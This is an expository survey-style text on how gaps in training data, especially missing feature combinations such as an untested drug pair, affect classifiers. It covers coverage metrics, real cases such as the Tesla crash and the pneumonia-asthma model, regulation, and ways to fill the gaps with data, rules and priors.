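| Objects and conditions | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, all conditions | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
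| People, clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| People, rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| People, fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |
| Trucks, foggy night | 0 | 1 | 33% | 0.667 |

The test photographs contained one truck on a foggy night, and the network missed it. The raw detection rate of 0% makes one photograph look like strong evidence. The formula gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.667, but the 33% comes entirely from the assumed rate of 50%. If the researchers had assumed 90%, the estimate would have been 60%. The uncertainty is therefore more useful than the estimate, since it shows an engineer that more photographs are needed. With no trucks at all, the estimate would be the assumed 50%, and the uncertainty would be 1, which clearly shows a gap in the data that an ordinary classifier's 5% would not reveal.

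The data support the conclusion that detection is worse for people in fog at dawn or dusk than for people overall. Herd and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion, listing this among the situations where detection seems adequate but remains uncertain. The detector found 5 of the 22 people in these conditions, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 42% on the true rate, well below the 65% for all conditions. The bound assumes independent detections and would be higher if several of the people appeared in the same photograph. These 22 people are fewer than one in 1,000 of those in the test, so they barely affect the overall rate.

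The method needs someone to choose the conditions and record them correctly. When the researchers deliberately assigned clear-day results to foggy dawns, even a small share of such errors visibly raised the estimate for fog. If nobody records a condition, such as a truck's colour, the method can't separate that condition's effects.

### The 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, while Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, was on, and the Tesla's driver died. The crash is often cited as an example of a rare combination. *Autonomous Systems*, a web page by the US standards institute NIST, attributes it to a "very rare four-factor combination" of a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and the truck's height and angle.

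The NTSB, the US transport safety board, investigated the accident and gave a different account. It found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way, combined with the car driver's conduct. CarAdvice's *Fatal Tesla Autopilot crash due to ‘over-reliance on automation, lack of safeguards’* reports the board's view that Autopilot worked as programmed, because its designers had not built it to recognise a crossing truck. Fortune (2017) reports that the board named the system's "operational design" as a contributing factor, because it let drivers go for long periods without steering or watching the road.

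Habib found in *Investigation PE 16-007*, a report for the US road-safety regulator, that the car's separate emergency-braking system also failed to respond. It gave no warning and did not brake, and the driver took no action either.

These findings don't clearly show that a missing combination caused the crash. If the system could not recognise crossing trucks at all, a dark truck against a grey sky might have led to the same result. Showing that the combination mattered would require changing the colour, sky, height and angle one at a time and finding that the car then braked. NIST's page includes no such test. The system's input also consisted of images and other sensor data, not a table with a column for each factor.

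The crash is better evidence about fallbacks. Autopilot relied on a person to handle whatever it could not, but its design allowed that person to stop paying attention. A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 5% for a patient on both drugs is in a similar position if the hospital expects doctors to catch the classifier's errors but doesn't tell them that the training data included no patients on both drugs.

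### Pneumonia and asthma

In the best-known medical example, researchers in the 1990s used tabular data to train models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 that one model learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the data because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more intensively.

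The data included no asthma patients who had received ordinary care, but following the model's advice would have put asthma patients in ordinary care. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die under intensive care and 20% would die under ordinary care, while 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital records correctly predicts 5% for asthma patients. It also scores well on held-out records because they come from the same hospitals. If doctors then give asthma patients ordinary care because their predicted risk is low, four times as many of them die.

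This gap is harder to find than the one in the drug table. The missing combination was asthma with ordinary care, but the model had no feature for intensity of care, so counting every combination of its features would have shown plenty of patients with asthma and no empty cell. People noticed the problem because the learned rule was readable and doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A less readable model could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

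### Standards and law

Traditional safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A classifier that returns 5% for an untested drug pair has no fault in this sense, because it is working as trained. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, is more relevant. According to the National Academies, it covers systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities, as well as foreseeable misuse. Both descriptions fit the Williston crash. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including its training and test data.

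In guidance published in 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned system will operate and to check their data against them. EASA distinguishes representative data, whose distribution resembles the one in operation, from complete data, which sufficiently cover the whole range of operating conditions. The drug table could be representative of the hospital's past patients, but it is incomplete for any use in which doctors may prescribe both drugs.

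Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system, and the provider must identify gaps in the data that could prevent compliance. These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

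Article 10 doesn't specify how many rows a combination needs, or whether developers must check pairs, 3-way combinations or only single values. Whether the data is adequate therefore largely depends on how the provider describes the intended purpose. If that purpose includes patients on both drugs, the empty cell is a gap the provider has to address. If it excludes them, the data may be formally adequate, but the hospital then needs a way to stop doctors from using the classifier on them.

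## Measuring which combinations a dataset lacks

A provider has to find the gaps in a dataset before it can report them. This is easy in a table with two drugs, but with hundreds of columns, someone has to decide which combinations to count, how many rows are enough and which missing combinations matter. Software testers faced the same problem when choosing program inputs, and several measures now applied to training data come from their work.

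### Combinatorial coverage

The t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset D is the share of possible t-way combinations that appear in it at least once. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write it as

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Here |Dᵗ| is the number of different t-way combinations in the data and |Uᵗ| is the number of valid t-way combinations. The two drugs have four possible pairs of values and the table contains three, so its 2-way coverage is 75%. Its 1-way coverage is 100%, because both "yes" and "no" appear for each drug.

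Cody and colleagues also count the label as a feature. The drug table then contains 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so coverage rises to 92% although the same pair is still missing. Adding other features can also raise coverage. If the drugs were two of twenty yes/no features and the same pair were the only one missing, coverage would be 759/760, or 99.9%. A list of the missing combinations is therefore more useful than the percentage.

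Coverage tends to fall quickly as t rises. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, gives an example with four yes/no features and only four rows: 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. Extending his count of pairs to other values of t gives:

| t | Possible combinations | Present | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 2 | 24 | 19 | 79% |
| 3 | 32 | 15 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 25% |

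Four rows are enough to cover 79% of the pairs because a combination counts as present if it appears in even one row. Adding one patient on both drugs would raise the drug table's coverage to 100%, but a doctor could learn almost nothing about the risk from that one patient.

### Comparing training data with data from use

Many possible combinations never occur in practice, so it can be more useful to compare the training data with the cases a classifier will actually meet. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed a measure for comparing two datasets in this way, known as set-difference coverage. For data from use T and training data S, it is

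SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

The numerator is the number of combinations that appear in T but not in S. A value of 0 means the training data contain every combination encountered in use, and 1 means they contain none.

Suppose a second hospital's records include patients on neither drug, on A only, on B only and on both. One of these four pairs is missing from the first hospital's table, so the measure is 25%. In the other direction it is 0%, because the second hospital has every pair the first has. If the comparison leaves out the label, it needs no outcomes, so the second hospital can make it before it starts using the classifier.

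Because the measure counts combinations rather than patients, it would be 25% whether one patient in 2,000 or half of all patients took both drugs. To see how many people are exposed to the gap, an analyst also needs the share of cases that contain at least one missing combination.

Kuhn illustrates the measure with a model that classifies satellite images of California by whether they show an aircraft. The 21,151 images from the south of the state and 10,849 from the north were described by 12 features, each divided into three bands of values. A model trained on the larger southern set did worse on northern images, but a model trained on the smaller northern set did not do worse on southern ones. The southern set lacked 12% of the pairs of feature values found in the northern images, while the northern set lacked 2% of those found in the southern images. This fits the idea that missing pairs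 caused the drop, but it is only one comparison, and the two regions may differ in other ways. Kuhn says the link between these percentages and accuracy needs much more work.

### Bands and impossible combinations

The choice of bands for a continuous feature such as age can hide a gap. Suppose the youngest patient on drug A is 62. If the bands are "under 60" and "60 and over", the count shows that no patient under 60 took A. If the boundary is 65 instead, the 62-year-old fills the cell for patients under 65 on A, so the count would not flag a 20-year-old on A as a missing combination. Narrow bands avoid this problem but leave more cells empty by chance.

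Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, propose splitting the bands until every case in a cell has the same chance of an error. This is a sensible aim, but nobody can check whether an empty cell meets it, and each split leaves fewer rows for checking the other cells.

The denominator must exclude impossible combinations, or a complete dataset would seem to have gaps. But if the hospital wrongly marks the drug pair as impossible, 2-way coverage rises from 75% to 100% without any new data. A coverage report should therefore list the excluded combinations.

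### Maximal uncovered patterns

If a dataset lacks a pair of feature values, it also lacks every larger combination that contains the pair. Suppose a table has twenty yes/no features, two of which record whether a person takes each of two drugs. If nobody takes both, that alone leaves 262,144 full combinations empty. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) describes a way to list only the most general gaps.

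A pattern is a set of values for some of the features. It is uncovered if fewer than τ rows match it, where τ is a threshold the analyst chooses. An uncovered pattern is maximal if removing any one of its values gives a pattern that at least τ rows match.

Suppose the hospital adds kidney disease to the drug table, with these counts:

| Drug A | Drug B | Kidney disease | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
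| no | no | no | 5,400 |
| no | no | yes | 600 |
| yes | no | no | 2,300 |
| yes | no | yes | 200 |
| no | yes | no | 1,480 |
| no | yes | yes | 20 |
| yes | yes | no | 0 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0 |

With τ = 30, every individual value is covered, but two pairs are uncovered. A with B has no rows, and B with kidney disease has 20. Both pairs are maximal because each of their values is covered on its own. The combinations in the last three lines of the table are also uncovered, but each contains one of these two pairs, so the hospital gets a list of two gaps instead of five.

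Asudeh and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 30 rows, a common rule of thumb in statistics. This threshold is low for a serious outcome such as a bleed, since a true risk of 9.5% is still plausible when none of 30 patients has bled.

Even a list of maximal patterns can be too long for any program to produce quickly. To prove this, Asudeh and colleagues construct a table with n rows and n yes/no features, where n is even. Row 1 has a "yes" only in column 1, row 2 only in column 2, and so on. They set τ to n/2 + 1. A pattern that requires "no" in half of the columns excludes the n/2 rows with a "yes" in one of those columns. It matches the other n/2 rows, one fewer than τ. Removing any one of its conditions adds one matching row, which brings the count to τ. Every choice of half the columns therefore gives a maximal uncovered pattern, and the number of choices grows exponentially with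 n, from 184,756 for 20 columns to about 138 billion for 40.

Real tables are usually easier to search. Adding a condition to a pattern can never add rows, so a search program can skip every pattern that adds conditions to an uncovered one. On a million Airbnb listings, the researchers' programs found all maximal patterns among up to 17 features in under two minutes. One program, when limited to single values and pairs, handled 35 features in about ten seconds.

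They also examined a table of US criminal defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica, using sex, age, race and marital status as features. With a threshold of 10 rows, each individual value was covered, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns: 19 pairs, 23 3-way combinations and 23 4-way combinations. One of the pairs, widowed Hispanic people, had only two rows. Before working out which data to collect, the researchers excluded some combinations as unrealistic, including people under 20 who were not single, although such people exist.

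### Why to check pairs first

Checking low values of t first finds the largest gaps. With yes/no features, a missing pair leaves a quarter of all full combinations without data, while a missing 4-way combination leaves a sixteenth. A missing pair is also less likely to be due to chance, because a pair appears in more rows on average than a larger combination does. A person can review a list of 19 pairs, but not a list of several thousand larger combinations.

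Studies of software failures also support starting with pairs. NIST examined the software failures behind 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States and counted how many factors each one involved. For example, a failure that occurs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300 involves two factors. According to Kuhn, a single factor caused 65% of the failures, and one or two factors caused 96%. In other software, such as browsers, servers and databases, the share of failures caused by a single factor varied widely, but no failure involved more than six.

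These percentages may not apply to learned models. A hand-written program often fails because a programmer made a mistake in a branch that depends on a few variables, and a test that reaches the branch can expose the mistake. A neural network runs the same code on every input. Its errors come from its fitted weights, and its output can depend on all the features at once. Kuhn lists it as an open question whether failures of autonomous systems also involve few factors.

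Covering a combination also means something different for a learned model. Running a conventional program on a pair of values shows how the program handles that test, but including a pair in the training data only gives a model the chance to learn from it, and the model may still get it wrong. A chart in the 2023 slides labels tested combinations "code works for these". *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* (Kuhn, 2024) includes a later version of the chart, which labels combinations in the training and test data "model works for these". That claim is too strong, because a classifier can be right about one patient on two drugs and wrong about the next patient on the same two drugs.

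Testers often build small test sets in which every pair of feature values occurs at least once. Wiesbrock and Großmann did this for a system that detects objects in photos, and also built sets for 3-way and 4-way combinations. None of these sets reproduced the accuracy its developers had reported, because the sets gave rare combinations about as much weight as common ones. In a second experiment, on pictures of pedestrians, choosing test cases according to how often each value occurs brought the result closer to the reported accuracy of about 95.5%. Extra weight on rare combinations can help in a safety test, but the tester should then report results for each combination instead of treating the overall score as an estimate of accuracy in use.

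### Whether coverage predicts errors

The main experiments on whether coverage predicts errors date from 2019 to 2023 and used small models. Cody and colleagues trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits, then tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether that digit has a closed loop, how dense the image is, and which of 25 regions it falls into when an autoencoder compresses it. Four features give each image six pairs of values. A "new pair" in the table is one that never occurred in the upright images.

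| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in upright images that rotated images lack | Pairs in rotated images that upright images lack | Accuracy on images without a new pair | Accuracy on images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
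| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network was less accurate on images with a new pair, which is the best evidence here that missing combinations are a warning sign. But images without a new pair accounted for most of the errors, with more than 90% at 15 degrees and about three quarters at 45 degrees. Rotation makes digits harder to read in ways that the four features don't fully record.

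Coverage of the whole dataset was a poorer guide. If missing combinations cause errors, accuracy should fall as the share of the rotated images' pairs that are missing from training rises. That share stayed between 5% and 10% and did not follow accuracy. The reverse share, of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell. But this relationship disappeared when the researchers left out the autoencoder region, because the other features hardly change when an image is rotated. The check also requires the true digit, so it can't be used to screen new images whose digit is unknown.

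In another experiment, Cody and colleagues compared a network trained on 9,000 images at 15 degrees with one trained on 12,000 images at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. They tested both on 30,000 images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The broader training set reduced the number of test images with a new pair from 1,337 to 232, and accuracy on the remaining images rose from 75% to 85%. Better coverage may not explain the higher accuracy, because the second network had more training images and had already learned from images at 30 degrees.

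Cody and colleagues presented their results as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that coverage measures for neural networks could be misleading. Li and colleagues studied coverage of a network's internal states. In their first experiments with natural inputs, a test set's coverage did not correlate with the number of errors the network made on it. They also argued that most possible combinations correspond to adversarial inputs, so covering more of them is weak evidence about ordinary use.

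Set-difference coverage avoids the second objection because it compares only combinations that occur in two real datasets. But the two groups measured different things, so the digit results don't refute the earlier experiments, although Cody and colleagues claim they do. The digit results show that coverage can track error when someone chooses the right features.

In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, Cody and Freeman (2023) used six small tables of 178 to 3,810 rows instead of images. They trained three kinds of classifier on each table and separated the test rows that each classifier got right from those it got wrong. They then calculated what share of the training combinations each group lacked. They reasoned that the larger the difference between the two shares, the better coverage predicts errors. They also tried metric learning, which transforms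 the features so that rows with different labels lie further apart. In 10 of 18 pairings of a table with a value of t (the number of features in a combination), at least one of three metric-learning methods increased the difference. Five pairings showed no clear change, and in the other three, all on a table of rice grains, the original features worked better.

The size of the groups may explain much of the difference. A classifier with 90% accuracy makes one error for every nine correct answers, and the smaller group will usually lack more combinations even if the errors are random. Cody and Freeman's method doesn't adjust for this. Consistent with this explanation, the difference grew with accuracy and was close to zero only for a decision tree with 48% accuracy, whose two groups were almost equal in size. The metric-learning methods also used the labels of the test rows, which would not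 be available in real use.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not settled the question for tabular data. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied how often combinations occur, not only whether they occur, in a pilot study of several classical learning algorithms on one open dataset. Making the frequencies more uneven sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it. Standard feature-importance scores did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it. A coverage report alone therefore can't show which gaps will cause errors.

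Two studies from 2026 use "coverage" in a different sense. One of them, *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, measures how well the artificial tables used to pretrain tabular foundation models cover real benchmark tables, based on which tables are close to one another. The model with the highest coverage, TabICLv2, had the best average error rank on two collections of classification tables. But on the larger collection, which has 181 tables, the model with the second-highest coverage had the worst error rank of the four models.

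*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance* (2026) studies how to select training examples and measures how well a selection covers the data in a model's internal representation. Within each experimental setting, selections with higher coverage tended to give more accurate classifiers, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. This result doesn't show whether a count of missing feature combinations predicts errors, because a medical dataset can have high coverage by this measure and still contain no patient who takes two particular drugs together.

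### Withholding known combinations

Coverage describes the data without testing the classifier. A more direct check is Valentin's test, which scores the classifier on combinations withheld from training.

Asudeh and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the table of defendants, using a decision tree that predicted repeat offending from the same four features. They set aside 20 of the table's 100 Hispanic women for testing, then trained the tree on all the other defendants who were not Hispanic women, plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining Hispanic women. With none in the training data, accuracy on the 20 test cases was below 50%, even though the data still included Hispanic men and other women. Accuracy rose as the researchers added Hispanic women, and the improvement slowed at around 40. Accuracy on a random test set was 76% throughout, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

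Chance is unlikely to explain the low score, even with only 20 cases. If the tree's true accuracy on this group were 76%, it would get fewer than half of 20 independent cases right only about 0.3% of the time. The effect also varied between groups. When the researchers withheld women recorded under "other races", accuracy on them was 39%, while for men in the same category it was 59%. The result for one withheld combination therefore doesn't reliably predict the result for another, so a useful test needs to cover many combinations.

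A hospital that records many drugs could withhold the patients on one known drug pair at a time, retrain the classifier, and compare its predicted risk with the rate observed in those patients. Each pair needs several hundred patients, because with 100 patients and a true risk of 7%, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by 2.6 percentage points. The hospital should look at the worst errors as well as the average. Because the classifier is retrained for each pair, the test measures how well the training method handles new pairs, not whether the final model is right about any particular one.

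Suppose the hospital tests a random sample of 60 pairs that each have plenty of patients, and all the predictions are acceptably close. By the rule of three, it can be 95% confident that the method fails on fewer than about 5% of all pairs with plenty of patients. This limit doesn't cover pairs that doctors avoid, because those pairs have too few patients to test.

The hospital can make the test more relevant by choosing pairs that are much rarer than they would be if doctors prescribed the drugs independently. For example, doctors may be partly avoiding a pair that appears 300 times when 2,000 would be expected. If the classifier underestimates the risk for several such pairs, the hospital has good reason not to trust its prediction for a pair that doctors avoid completely. Accurate predictions for these pairs would be weaker evidence that the classifier can be trusted on the avoided pair,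 because doctors may have given them only to patients with a low risk of bleeding.

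## Supplying the missing information with data, rules and prior knowledge

A hospital can't learn the risk of taking both drugs by retraining a classifier on the same 10,000 patients. The missing information has to come from new patients or from what people already know about the drugs.

### Collecting the missing rows

Random sampling is a slow way to fill a gap, because a rare drug pair may turn up only a few hundred times in hundreds of thousands of patients. In targeted collection, researchers look for these patients directly, for instance by asking other hospitals for records of them. The request must cover everyone who took both drugs, because if hospitals send only the cases that doctors remember, patients who bled will be overrepresented.

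One new row can fill several gaps at once. Asudeh and colleagues show that finding the smallest set of rows that fills all the gaps is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every table. Their program instead repeatedly picks the combination that fills the most remaining gaps. For the table of criminal defendants, it selected five kinds of people whose data would fill every gap among the pairs the researchers considered realistic.

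The smallest set of new data isn't always the most informative. In the drug table with kidney disease, fewer than 30 patients took both A and B, and fewer than 30 took B and had kidney disease. Adding 30 patients who took both drugs and had kidney disease would bring both counts to at least 30, whereas filling each gap separately would take 40 patients. But the table would still contain nobody who took both drugs and had healthy kidneys.

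The classifier must also be able to use the new rows. Suppose the hospital obtains records of 600 patients on both drugs, 180 of whom (30%) bled. Logistic regression without an interaction term can't match all four rates. It would predict 24% for patients on both drugs, and its other predictions would get worse: 1.4% for neither drug, 5.4% for A only and 7.4% for B only. With an interaction term, it would match all four rates.

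### Designed experiments and covering arrays

Records from other hospitals still reflect doctors' choices about who gets which drugs. Randomly assigning patients to the four cells removes this problem, but it requires a large trial. If the true risks are 2% with neither drug, 4% and 5% with each drug alone, and 10% with both, the interaction on the risk scale is three percentage points. Detecting it with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 1,700 patients in each cell.

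With more features, an experimenter can't try every full combination. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and Naserasr, 2019) defines a covering array of strength t as a table in which, for any t columns, every possible combination of values occurs in at least one row. For twenty yes/no features, eight rows can cover all 760 pairs of values.

To build such an array, write "no" for every feature in the first row. For each feature, choose four of the other seven rows and write "yes" in those, using a different choice for each feature. There are 35 ways to choose four rows out of seven, which is enough for twenty features. Now take any two features:

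- Both are "no" in the first row.
- Both are "yes" in at least one row, because two sets of four can't fit into seven rows without overlapping.
- Each is "yes" somewhere that the other is "no", because the two sets are the same size but not identical.

Seven rows are enough for at most 15 features, so the minimum for twenty features is eight rows. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011) credits Rényi, Katona, and Kleitman and Spencer with solving this problem for pairs of yes/no features. For features with more than two values, mathematicians know the minimum number of rows only in some cases.

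*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues) calls these arrays an important tool in software testing. A tester can run a program on eight inputs and see whether it fails. Eight patients would reveal very little about bleeding, because with twenty features even a logistic regression without interactions has 21 coefficients to estimate. If the features were drugs, the seven patients who took any would take about 11 each on average, which no doctor would prescribe. If one of them bled, any of about 55 pairs of drugs might be responsible. Covering arrays are more useful for a simulator or a laboratory, where each test is inexpensive and its result is nearly certain.

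### Active learning guided by coverage

Sometimes the features are already recorded and only the labels are expensive. A hospital might know which drugs 50,000 patients took but need a specialist to read each file and decide whether the patient had a severe bleed. In active learning, a program chooses which records to send for labelling.

*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) scored each unlabelled row by the combinations it contains that no labelled row has. Each missing t-way combination added 1/t to the score, for t up to six. One method picked the rows with the highest scores. Another multiplied the score by the model's uncertainty about the row's label.

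The researchers tested these methods on six public tabular datasets. They used a random forest to help choose the rows, then also trained a decision tree and a support vector machine (another kind of classifier) on the same rows. They measured F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, as the number of labelled rows grew. In the table below, 0 is the worst of the seven methods they compared and 1 is the best, and each figure is the median over the six datasets.

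| Method of choosing rows | Random forest | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Uncertainty only | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Disagreement among three classifiers | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Coverage only | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Coverage × uncertainty | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

This scale exaggerates small differences. In the original units, the combined method beat random choice in 14 of 18 comparisons, by at most 6.5%. Coverage alone did worse than random choice in 13 of the 18, probably because it selects unusual rows for labeling even when their labels are easy to predict.

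The experiment measured average performance, so it doesn't show whether the methods reduce errors on missing combinations. Active learning only selects which existing rows to label, so if none of the 50,000 patients took both drugs, it can't reveal the risk of combining them.

### When nobody can collect the data

Collecting data on a dangerous combination can cause harm. If the pair's true risk were 30%, about six of the 20 patients needed to reveal it would have a severe bleed. A trial becomes harder to justify as suspicion of the pair grows, and it would be unethical to assign patients to the pair if doctors have good reason to suspect it and can prescribe something else.

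Other fields allow more freedom to collect the missing data. A bank can approve a few loans that it would normally refuse and accept any losses as the cost of the data. A car maker can test a dangerous combination of weather and traffic in a simulator, although the results depend on how accurate the simulator is.

Researchers can use indirect evidence about a suspected drug pair. A laboratory can test whether one drug blocks the enzyme that clears the other. Some patients will have taken both by accident or because they had no alternative, and their records may show a large risk. Voluntary reports of bleeds can show that a bleed is possible, but not how often it happens, because they don't include the patients who took both drugs without harm.

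### Synthetic rows

A generator is a model that learns the patterns in a table and produces artificial rows with similar patterns. If it treats the two drugs as independent, 10,000 artificial rows will include about 375 patients on both. The generator must also label each of these patients. Since the table has no outcomes for the drug combination, their bleeding rate reflects only the generator's assumptions.

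These rows can do harm by hiding the gap. Suppose the generator assumes additive risk and labels 26 of the 375 patients as having bled. An analyst who didn't know the rows were generated would estimate a 7% risk of bleeding, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 10%. Pairwise coverage would rise from 75% to 100%, and a detector that looks up missing pairs would stop flagging this pair.

Resampling methods, which analysts often use when one class is rare, have related problems. Copying existing rows adds no examples of a missing combination, and it makes a rare combination look better documented than it is. If ten patients took both drugs and none had a bleed, copying each patient's row 100 times would lower the calculated upper bound on their risk from 26% to 0.3% without adding any information.

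SMOTE, a widely used alternative, creates new rows between existing rows of the rare class. Given one patient who bled on drug A and another who bled on drug B, it might create a patient with 0.4 of drug A and 0.6 of drug B. If the software counts any value above zero as "yes", this becomes a patient on both drugs. Since SMOTE works within one class, every such patient would have the label "bleed", and a flexible classifier could learn a bleeding risk near 100% for patients on both drugs.

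Methods that mix values from different rows can also produce impossible combinations. If a row takes its sex from one patient and its pregnancy status from another, it may describe a pregnant man, the example Asudeh and colleagues use for their validation rules. Such rules can remove impossible rows, but they can't correct a wrong label on a possible row.

### Generating new combinations with SEDGE

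*Structural Extrapolated Data Generation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies when a generator can go beyond its training data. The paper's method, SEDGE, produces cases that meet a new combination of requirements (called "specifications"). In the running example, the training pictures include peacocks and animals eating ice cream, but no peacock eating ice cream.

Most image generators treat the specifications as causes of a picture's features. SEDGE assumes the reverse, that the features determine whether each specification is met. It relies on three main conditions:

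- Given the features, the specifications are independent of one another.
- Each specification occurs somewhere in the training data.
- The specifications share as few features as possible.

The training data determine the whole distribution of cases that meet two specifications if the specifications share no features, but generally not if they share one, such as the beak of a bird that is eating. SEDGE can still construct some valid cases if at least one value of the shared feature occurs with each specification. Approximating the whole distribution also requires assuming that the cases missing from the training data are rare in the wider population.

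In the drug table, the specifications could be "takes A" and "takes B", and the features could be the medical conditions that lead doctors to prescribe each drug. SEDGE might then describe the kind of patient who would need both. It couldn't determine whether that patient would bleed, because bleeding is an effect of the drugs and SEDGE assumes that specifications have no effect on features.

Zhang and colleagues tested SEDGE on artificial data with three features and two specifications, leaving one region of specification values out of training. Of five models, the one with SEDGE's full structure produced the cases closest to the withheld ones. They had generated the data with this structure, so the test shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. They also present image examples in which SEDGE follows unusual prompts better than a much larger model. Neither experiment used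 real tabular data.

### Rules, constraints and priors

Experts often know something about a combination that no patient in the training data has. The table below shows how four kinds of knowledge would change the prediction for the two drugs.

| Knowledge added | Risk on both drugs | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a drug never lowers the risk | at least 5% | the model overestimates the risk when one drug protects against the other |
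| The drugs add at least as much risk together as separately | at least 7% | the same, by a larger margin |
| Similar pairs usually interact (a prior) | 23%, with a 95% range of 10% to 44% | the estimate starts too high and new data correct it slowly |
| Always treat patients on both drugs | no estimate | treatment is unnecessary until someone removes the rule |

The first line is a monotonicity constraint. It would raise the predictions of nearest neighbours (4.4%) and the random forest (4.5%) to 5%, and leave the other models' predictions unchanged. This removes the absurd prediction that adding drug A makes patients on B safer. But 5% is below the 6.25% threshold for protective treatment, so doctors who followed these models would still wait. The stronger constraint in the second line would change their decision.

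Some programs, including LightGBM, can enforce monotonicity exactly. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) instead asked GPT-5 to build decision trees that obeyed this constraint. The violation rate was zero to two decimal places on three of four datasets, and about one case in 200 on the fourth. Ordinary decision trees violated the constraint much more often, including in half of the cases on a loan dataset. A written request can therefore work well, but it doesn't guarantee monotonicity.

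A hard rule bypasses the model. With the harm values used earlier, a rule that always treats patients on both drugs prevents a lot of harm if the pair is dangerous and does little harm if it is safe. A rule that declares the pair safe needs much better evidence, because it does a lot of harm if it is wrong and prevents little if it is right. The absence of a known interaction isn't such evidence if nobody has studied the pair.

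An informative prior is more flexible because data can outweigh it. Suppose pharmacologists have studied similar pairs and expect the interaction coefficient β₃ to be about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Logistic regression then predicts a 23% risk of bleeding for patients on both drugs, instead of 9.7%. If the prior is wrong and the true risk is 4%, the estimate will be about 8.5% after 100 such patients, four of whom bled. After 1,000 patients and 40 bleeds, it will be about 4.7%.

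### Testing expert beliefs against data

Experts can be wrong, so their beliefs need testing where data exist. In *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026) tested experts' beliefs about a robot that buries power cables at offshore wind farms. They wanted to predict sudden peaks in the force on the part that pushes the cable into the seabed. Four experts offered seven beliefs about the causes, and the researchers turned the testable ones into features for a logistic regression.

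At the first site, data from 42 cables supported two of the beliefs, including that pushing the cable deeper causes peaks. Adding such features roughly halved the false alarms for the same share of peaks caught. The study doesn't report the false-alarm rates, so the size of the practical benefit is unclear.

The data didn't support the common belief that speeding up causes peaks. But crews tend to speed up when conditions are good, which could hide a real effect, just as careful prescribing can make a dangerous drug pair look safe. The result is therefore weak grounds for telling crews that speeding up is harmless.

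The researchers couldn't test three other beliefs at the first site because its soil was uniform and free of boulders. A second site had harder, more varied soil. Boulders alone had no consistent effect there, but peaks were more likely where boulders and dense soil occurred together. The researchers could not have found this interaction in the first site's data. A closer look at the cable also showed that a correlation at the second site between another layer of very dense sand and an absence of peaks was spurious. If the model had been harder to read, people might have turned that correlation into a dangerous operating rule.

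### Language models as a source of knowledge

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about medicine, engineering and finance, so they may contain information about a feature combination that is missing from a table of training data. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova et al., 2026) uses a benchmark called TabLens to examine the related question of whether written knowledge can replace labelled examples when labels are scarce.

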